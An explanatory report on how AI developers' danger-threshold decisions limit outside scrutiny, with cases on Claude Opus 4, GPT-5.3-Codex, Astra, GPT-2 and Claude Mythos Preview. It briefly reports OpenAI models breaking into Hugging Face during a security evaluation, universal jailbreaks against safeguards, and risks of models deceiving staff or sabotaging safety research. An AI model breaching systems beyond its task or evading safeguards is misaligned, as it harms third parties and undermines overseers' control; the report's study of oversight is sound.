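# When AI developers decide that a model is dangerous: effects on independent scrutiny

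## How a danger threshold can limit who examines a model

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Many have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that lists the levels of ability the company considers dangerous (capability thresholds) and the precautions it will take when a model reaches one. The developer usually decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, a decision called the threshold determination.

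A developer that finds a model dangerous may choose restricted release, giving the model only to organisations or people that the developer or a government has approved. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Restricted release can exclude independent evaluators, the outside people and bodies who test models or check the company's claims, and who are best placed to show that the developer got something wrong. An ordinary public release gives them at least black-box access, which lets them send the model inputs and read its outputs but not inspect its internals or training. Under restricted release they may not have even that.

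### Who makes the decision

At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the final determination about the models' risks is made by two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the version that took effect in July, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what the models can do, what precautions are in place, how much danger remains, and whether Anthropic believes it has crossed any threshold. Colleagues criticise the draft, and the company will "usually" ask trusted outsiders for comments as well. After the two officials make their determination, they share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only if Anthropic's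 case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

A full external review is compulsory only when Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and has also cut so much from the public Risk Report that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The reviewer sees a nearly complete text, may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish criticism of the report and of the company's conduct during the review. The reviewer cannot publish confidential information, so the review can still be redacted, meaning that material is removed at the developer's request before publication. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026), since April 2026 the Trust can also request a review on its own initiative, and it approves the choice of reviewer.

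Much of this dates from February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy. The original 2023 version tied each level of capability to a set of required precautions. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put those precautions in place before reaching the next level. The rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. It cited a collective action problem in which the least careful developers set the pace if careful ones stop while others carry on. In return, the company took on new duties to publish, chiefly the Risk Reports, and Anthropic (2026) presented the revision of its "voluntary framework" as a way to make its decisions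 more transparent and accountable. It also wrote that it could not yet specify in great detail in advance which tests would settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. The policy now depends less on fixed rules and more on published reasoning, so it matters more who can check that reasoning.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Staff submit the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company, which can find that the model has crossed a danger threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The group then recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation while a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI describes the determination as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, so test scores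 alone don't settle it.

OpenAI uses two danger levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of route to such harm. Both need adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

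Outside input is optional under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI will work with third parties to test capabilities if it deems that a deployment warrants deeper tests, and then "when available and feasible". The Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to hear independent experts. In May 2026 the company added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets Californian and European law, and again wrote that it "may" seek outside experts. When introducing that document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework.

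Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, which it has since revised, internal councils reviewed and approved the company's response after tests triggered an alert, and the company could decide what to tell outsiders.

### How firmly the frameworks bind

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), a study done at SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies. Its 65 weighted criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Each score is accompanied by quotations from the framework and the researchers' reasoning. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

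Those percentages need careful interpretation because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risk for decades. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do. Anthropic's 34% is for the policy it had before the February rewrite.

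The results on governance are more directly relevant to threshold decisions. Of the four areas, governance had the widest gap between the best available practice (75%) and the median (20%). The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues found that mechanisms for independent oversight were largely absent.

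They also found that most companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant steps such as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final decision or a veto. An outsider can hardly show that a company broke a promise to consider something, though some of this vagueness is reasonable when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. The wording matters legally in California, where a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation, and a loosely worded framework gives a court little basis for finding one.

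### The argument in steps

The worry about self-made determinations runs as follows:

1. The developer writes the criterion, including the tests that stand in for it.
2. The developer holds the evidence: the test results, the internal versions of the model and the record of its training.
3. The developer decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.
4. A finding that it has crossed justifies giving fewer people access.
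5. With less access, outsiders have less chance of showing that the finding was mistaken or that the safeguards are weak.

A company acting in good faith could follow its own policy exactly and still end up with fewer people able to correct it.

On 11 August 2026, Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, reported that OpenAI was tightening restrictions on testing its Astra model. A week later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it did, making Astra the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. The company had concluded that Astra, suitably equipped, could find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to exploit them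 without human direction. The same day, Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that OpenAI would soon release Astra broadly but give only a limited group of testers its full power.

A researcher outside that group could still probe the safeguards on the public version. But checking whether Astra deserved the Critical label would require access to the abilities OpenAI was holding back.

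The first three steps describe Anthropic and OpenAI fairly well. Both publish the wording of their thresholds but reveal less about their tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the framework gives no details of OpenAI's capability evaluations. A reader can therefore know what Critical means but be unable to tell whether a model meets that threshold. The developer also controls who runs the tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI maintained that the team remained, and outsiders had little means of settling the dispute.

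The fourth step of the argument is the most open to challenge. A danger that justifies withholding a model from the public may not justify withholding it from a vetted laboratory with good security. The conclusion follows only if the restriction also applies to evaluators. An access floor would prevent that by promising independent evaluators, in advance, a minimum level of access that a threshold determination cannot remove. External adjudication would change the third step by letting a body other than the developer make or overrule the determination. Published criteria help with the first step, and a regulator with a right to see the test results helps with the second.

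### When the finding is "below the threshold"

A developer's decision that a model is below a danger threshold can also limit outside scrutiny. Under Anthropic's policy, if the company concludes that no model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, it may publish a heavily cut Risk Report without the outside review that would otherwise be required. Readers of the public version might then be unable to judge that conclusion, and no outside reviewer would have to see the full text. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has not crossed a threshold and recommend no further action. The company wrote that it may seek outside tests of its safeguards "in particular" for models above its High threshold.

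When a developer decides that a model is below the danger threshold, the model will often go on general sale, so anybody can test its behaviour from the outside. Outside evaluators still lack the developer's evidence, which can matter a great deal when the question is how much the model speeds up research inside the company that built it. A company that wanted to use these decisions to its own advantage would be more likely to find its models safe than dangerous, because crossing a threshold brings expensive safeguards and delay. For example, the 2025 Preparedness Framework called for halting further development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate protections.

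In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted in the same notice that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous one. This weakens the objection in this case, because the finding did not end disclosure. The objection is weakened further because the Trust can request a review and Anthropic must show the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version hides too much. However, all of these checks are part of Anthropic's own governance.

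### The security case for restricting access

If a developer is right that a model is dangerous, restricting access to it is what the developer's framework is meant to do. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI considered Astra considerably more capable at cyber tasks than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company was being especially cautious after the Hugging Face incident, in which its models had broken into a platform for sharing AI models during a security evaluation. OpenAI's framework lists "trust-based access" among the possible safeguards against malicious users. Under this safeguard, a developer can argue that a model is safe to deploy because the people who get it will not use it to cause severe harm.

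Every outside account weakens that argument somewhat. A thief can steal a password, an evaluator's employee can misuse a login, and a small research group is unlikely to secure its computers as well as a large company does. Evaluators also tend to need the most dangerous version of a model. When OpenAI measures capability, it uses a version that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds, since refusals would hide what the model can do. An outsider repeating the measurement needs a similar version, and a stolen account with access to it would be worth far more to an attacker than an ordinary customer's account.

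Restricting a model also costs the developer money, so a restriction alone is poor evidence of a bad motive. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A company that only wanted to avoid critics could do so more cheaply. A reputation for building formidable models has some commercial value, but probably not enough to explain giving up sales of them.

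The security case supports controlling access, but developers can do that and still give a few outsiders deep access. Evaluators can work on the developer's premises and equipment, under the same monitoring as staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), reported that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, whom he had proposed giving "employee-like access". He also called for legislation on testing and auditing. If a leading developer thinks it can manage the security risk, other developers that refuse all such access need a more specific justification than the model's danger.

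OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. This caution is sensible when a missed danger could be catastrophic. But it also means that a developer can restrict access to a model because it is unsure how dangerous the model is, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

### What would count as evidence of misuse

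Outsiders can rarely observe a developer's motives for restricting access to a model, so they have to judge by how it applies the restrictions. The clearest sign would be unequal treatment of similar applicants, such as a company rejecting a research group that has criticized it on security grounds while admitting a paying customer whose security is no better. Even then, the difference may be justified, because some commercial partners run software that a hacking model could attack and have good reason to get the model early so they can fix that software.

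In 2024, Anthropic described a planned system of tiered access in which it would vet partners for their trustworthiness and for how beneficial their intended use was. These criteria are reasonable, but they are loose enough that a critic could be turned down without learning why. A suspicious observer would therefore need to know the standards for admission and the names of those admitted.

The timing of a restriction is weaker evidence of motive, because a security incident creates both bad publicity and a sound reason for caution. OpenAI tightened its testing of Astra within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, and the dates alone cannot show whether publicity or caution prompted the change. A restriction still looks bad if it comes days after an embarrassing outside report, and worse if the developer had known about the danger for months and done nothing.

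The breadth of a restriction may indicate whether a finding of danger accounts for it. A finding about a model's hacking ability explains why a developer would withhold hacking tools, but not why it would refuse a researcher who wants to measure political bias in the public version, or turn down an evaluator who offers to work under supervision at the company's offices. Refusing the researcher because the model is dangerous is also hard to reconcile with assuring customers that the public version is safe to use under the same safeguards.

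### Five questions for each case

Cases differ a good deal in who holds which power, and five questions bring the differences out.

- **Who decides?** The person who signs the determination may not be the one who prepared it. At OpenAI a committee recommends and the leadership decides.
- **Are the criteria public?** A published threshold is only part of the answer. Outsiders also need to know the tests and the results that would count as crossing.
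- **Who can check the evidence?** Reading a summary, reading the full internal report and rerunning the tests are very different degrees of checking.
- **What happens to outside access?** The answer should cover independent evaluators separately from the public, and it should cover findings of "below the threshold" as well as "above".
- **Who can overrule the decision?** An outside reviewer who may publish a disagreement can embarrass a developer. Only a body with authority over the determination can change it.

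Anthropic wrote in its policy that the best arrangement would likely be for third parties to determine which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Until such a system exists, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

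## Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex: decisions made when tests were inconclusive

Tests often leave a developer unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied the stronger precautions whenever they "cannot rule out" that it has. The developer then determines only that the model may have crossed the threshold, without having to establish that it did.

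Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the safety report published with the models, distinguishes two kinds of test. Developers can be confident that a model is below the threshold if it does badly on a rule-out test, and they have positive evidence that it is above if it does well on a rule-in test. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually need human participants and are harder to run. A model can easily do too well on rule-out tests for the developer to be confident that it is below the threshold, even though no one has shown that it is dangerous.

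When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it explained that its policy at the time required the stronger safeguards both for a model that had reached a threshold and for one that the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below it. This makes a restriction hard to contest, because it is much harder for an outsider to show that a developer ought to be certain than to show that a finding of danger is wrong.

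### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, a set of safeguards it had not used before. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic focused on biology.

Anthropic's most informative test was a trial in which groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, people using Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people using Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic divided the assisted score by the unassisted one to get the "uplift", which was 2.53 for Opus 4.

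Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower limit, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the danger. That seems reasonable with such small groups, because the uplift would have been about 2.9 if the internet-only group had scored 22% rather than 25%.

Still, the numerical limit did not decide the matter. The upper limit could not have decided it either. The unassisted group scored 25%, so an uplift of 5 would have required a score of 125%, which was impossible however dangerous the model was.

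The other results were mixed:

- On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would have ruled the danger out and a score above 80% would have counted as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other.
- On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat the experts on 17. The level of concern was 27, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had managed 18.
- Deloitte's biosecurity staff found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

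Anthropic said it was unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with theory, and how an uplift measured on written plans translates into the real world. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the worry was a model helping a novice terrorist make a much more destructive weapon, and that the company acts when it isn't sure it can rule that out.

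Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed the new safeguards and might withdraw them if it did not. It gives no date for deciding. In a later account of its testing work, Anthropic still described the decision to activate the safeguards as precautionary.

Ordinary users could use Opus 4 from its release, but classifiers, which are AI models trained to recognise certain content, now monitored their inputs and the model's outputs and blocked a narrow range of harmful material. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, but Anthropic still expected them to block some legitimate questions by mistake. Most of the remaining ASL-3 measures protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft.

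Vetted organisations could get exemptions from some of the classifiers. They needed an established relationship with Anthropic, proof that they were legitimate, basic security and a record of following the usage policy. The first condition favours existing partners, and independent critics are less likely to be among them. Experienced testers could also apply to join a bug bounty, which paid for "universal jailbreaks", methods of prompting that reliably defeat the safeguards. The bounty let outsiders test the safeguards but did not help them check whether Opus 4 had needed those safeguards.

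Outside access shrank only slightly. Because of the classifiers, a biologist with an ordinary account could learn less about the model's knowledge of pathogens. She could not have repeated Anthropic's trial even without them, because it used a version of the model without safeguards, which ordinary customers had never had. Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results from the public as too sensitive, but shared the complete assessment with its outside testing partners. Outsiders could also challenge the public evidence, and Ho and Berg, at the research group Epoch AI, asked exactly how Anthropic had reached its conclusion.

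### How much room an inconclusive test leaves

An invented example shows how much depends on choices that the developer makes before and after a test. Suppose that a company sets its threshold at a 50% success rate on some hacking task, and that its model succeeds in 44% of 40 trials. (Forty trials can't give exactly 44%, but the round figure makes the comparison below simpler.)

The 44% is an estimate of the model's true success rate, and luck could have pushed it up or down. If p is the measured rate and n the number of independent trials, an approximate 95% interval for the true rate is

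p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.44 and n = 40, the standard error is about 0.078 and the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 29% to 59%. Because this range includes the 50% threshold, the company could defend saying either that the model may have crossed it or that nothing shows it has.

If the company runs 400 trials and again measures 44%, the margin of error falls to about 5 points and the interval narrows to about 39–49%, which excludes the threshold. About 263 trials would have been enough to exclude it. If the company stops at 40, it can still conclude that the result is on either side of the threshold, whether or not it meant to leave both conclusions open.

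Next, the company's engineers improve the model's instructions and give it better tools. Researchers call this elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. The score rises to 52% over 400 trials, and the result is inconclusive again.

| Test | 95% interval | Precautions unless danger is ruled out | Precautions only if danger is shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 trials, score 44% | 29–59% | Apply | Do not apply |
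| 400 trials, score 44% | 39–49% | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| 400 trials with better elicitation, score 52% | 47–57% | Apply | Do not apply |

The last two columns differ only in the burden of proof. A company that ran few trials could justify restricting its model because it hadn't ruled out danger, or avoid safeguards because danger hadn't been proven, depending on which it wanted. Publishing the number of trials, the elicitation methods and the burden of proof before the test would remove much of this freedom.

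There are innocent reasons for small tests, though. A study like Anthropic's with 400 participants would take up to 800 person-days. And if the task is a poor guide to real attacks, running more trials would only measure performance on that task more precisely.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, a High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws.

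OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), where he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

OpenAI had chosen three tests as early warnings, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all of them. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High model. On the first test, a set of professional hacking puzzles, GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On the second, which measures how consistently a model can attack flawed web applications, it scored 90% and its predecessor scored 87%, a difference of about one of the 34 challenges.

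GPT-5.3-Codex improved most on the third test, in which the model attacks a simulated computer network. It passed 12 of 15 scenarios, while its predecessor passed 8. OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. Under that rule, a model that succeeds one time in ten would still pass with a probability of about 81%, if the trials are independent. The rule is a sensible way to avoid missing a danger, because a real attacker can also try repeatedly, but it is a weaker guide to whether a model can attack reliably.

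An outside security company, Irregular, tested a near-final version and got less alarming results. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of the challenges on network attacks, 72% of those on finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% of those on evading detection. OpenAI's older GPT-5.2-thinking matched or beat it in every category, although Irregular used different software to run that model. In a separate test of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges. Another developer could have rated the model below High on the same evidence.

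### Trusted Access for Cyber

Alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI launched an identity-checked programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a defender or an attacker, so the company wanted to consider who was asking as well as what they asked.

Anyone who logged in could use the model's advanced hacking abilities by default. Users who often did high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep that access, and security teams that wanted more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only tier. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work.

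The filters hindered honest researchers. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only about 24% of the model responses that OpenAI's main monitor flagged belonged to the risky categories. The share was probably different in everyday use, but OpenAI accepted that it would block some harmless work to catch more attacks. It also sent some high-risk requests to a less capable model. An evaluator measuring hacking ability from an ordinary account could therefore have been testing the weaker model part of the time.

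These rules reduced unverified researchers' access, and verified researchers later gained some. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift in April from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them. OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to Tech Brew's *Calculated risks*, the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which has fewer guardrails than the standard version. But OpenAI built the programme for people defending computer systems, and its list of supported uses does not include checking the company's claims about its models.

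Government evaluators had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. The UK AI Security Institute spent about 10 hours attacking the safeguards by hand and developed a universal jailbreak, which OpenAI disclosed in the system card. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model's hacking abilities and used it to find new software flaws. Treating the model as High capability did not prevent this outside testing, although OpenAI chose who got early access.

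### The Midas Project's complaint and SB 53

OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against outsiders misusing a High cyber model, and against the model itself misbehaving during large-scale use inside OpenAI, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the strongest criticism of the release, a complaint by the watchdog group the Midas Project that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the second kind of safeguard.

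OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the system card, OpenAI had already called its own wording "ambiguous" and explained that it had meant to require the internal safeguards only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

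OpenAI's reading makes some sense as safety policy, since a model that can't pursue a plan for long is less able to sabotage anything. But the evidence for applying it to this model was weak. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. In the same system card, it also wrote that the network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy" and reported that US government testers had seen the model make progress over tens of hours.

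OpenAI had therefore treated the model as dangerous when it was unsure about hacking, but treated the safeguards as unnecessary when it was unsure about autonomy. The second choice mattered because OpenAI's internal monitoring reviewed activity only after the fact, which the company acknowledged would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use.

The dispute mattered legally because of SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls it the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they will prevent catastrophic risks, which Nolan describes as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Developers must follow their frameworks and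 must not make misleading statements about their compliance.

Under SB 53, each company writes the framework that the state then enforces. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, described the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice," be honest about it, and change it as needed. If OpenAI had added its condition about autonomy to the framework before the release, the complaint would have had little basis. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that AI companies are writing the standards by which others judge them.

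The complaint does not appear to have led to a public ruling. In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026, but Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported that the investigation behind the lawsuit began after the July attack on Hugging Face. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws.

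The lawsuit concerns a closely related risk. California alleges that OpenAI knew certain models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The attack shows that a model can cause serious harm while a company is still using it internally. However, it came from different, newer models, so it can't show that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the missing safeguards.

### Astra, August 2026

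After the Hugging Face attack, critics accused OpenAI of being too slow to recognize a danger. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, quoted several who thought the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. Johnston agreed but saw room for dispute. One route to Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were serious enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold.

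Two weeks later, OpenAI applied the "cannot rule out" standard to a different model, Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after recent tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It wrote that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including Sol, as High. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay in releasing Astra.

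OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It had also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

The Critical finding of 1 September ended the uncertainty less than four weeks later. In tests that OpenAI described that day, experts had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. Opening a single file in the browser let Astra run commands on the computer. These results are much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-5.3-Codex.

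The August decision delayed the public's first access to Astra. OpenAI planned to let government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" test the model, and to recommend security controls to outside testers for the riskier work. The security case for restriction supports roughly this arrangement, provided some of the selected organisations are willing to disagree with OpenAI.

The September release plan was more restrictive for everyone else. OpenAI's published results for Astra came from a version with access to Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, not the default version most outsiders would get. OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work to fix their own security flaws.

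## GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview: models withheld by their makers

OpenAI first withheld a model, GPT-2, in February 2019, before any AI company had a frontier safety framework. GPT-2 wrote text by predicting one word after another, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that some researchers thought the decision was a wise precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

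OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. It published a small version straight away, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions with four research groups, and most of their work related directly to OpenAI's reason for holding the model back. Cornell University tested how credible people found the model's writing, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use it, the University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output.

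Outsiders could also check OpenAI's claims without its permission. In August 2019 two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replica of the full-size GPT-2, which they had trained for about $50,000.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Readers in a Cornell study had given the model's output a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for the next smaller version. Middlebury researchers had found only that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, not that any had done so.

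This doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong to wait, since nobody knows what an immediate release would have led to. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good because the work was so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent. In 2026, training a copy of a leading model would cost far too much for a pair of researchers. If the developer withholds such a model, outsiders need the developer's permission to study it or have to use other models.

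### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to organisations that would use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's staff had been given an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's internal systems.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's developers don't know about, and exploiting it means creating a working attack that uses it.

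The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection and gave Mythos Preview a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file. Another copy then read the reports and judged whether each flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. They revealed a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, and produced several dozen other findings.

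Mythos Preview improved most at building exploits. Anthropic's researchers tested it and the older Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of flaws from the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, later named this ability as one of the main reasons for restricting the model.

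Anthropic could not publish most of its evidence because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify, and they published cryptographic hashes of some of the withheld documents. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and the document can't be recovered from it. Once Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. Anthropic promised to publish the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the people responsible for the software.

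The hashes stop Anthropic from inventing or improving a discovery afterwards. They can't show whether a discovery is typical, because Anthropic chose which ones to hash and didn't have to publish hashes for false alarms.

### A restriction without a threshold

Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking skills, not because the model had crossed one of the company's capability thresholds. In a footnote to the system card, it wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

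Anthropic did assess the model under the policy, for four kinds of danger:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed this threshold and applied its strong safeguards anyway.
- **New chemical and biological weapons.** It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold and that the risk would stay low even with a general release.
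- **Misaligned models**, meaning ones that act against their developer's intentions. It put the risk at very low, but higher than for earlier models.
- **Automated research.** It concluded that the model was below the threshold, with less confidence than for any previous model.

None of these covers customers using the model to break into computers. Anthropic grades cyber risk under a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic launched the more capable Mythos 5.1 in September and placed it in the framework's lower risk category, but still restricted it.

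A company needs some freedom to act on a danger that its rules did not anticipate. It would have been strange for Anthropic to release a model it thought dangerous just because the danger was missing from a list. But this freedom also meant that Anthropic had no published test for withholding Mythos Preview and no test that would have obliged it to stop. Outsiders had no threshold determination to contest, and an access floor that applied only when a developer made one would not have helped them. To help, the floor would have to apply to any restriction that a developer justifies on safety grounds.

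The policy did impose one duty on Anthropic, to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changed its view of the risks. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that Anthropic missed the deadline. Anthropic's system card contains such a discussion, so the dispute is about when it was due. On launch day, Anthropic wrote that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

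### Who got into Project Glasswing

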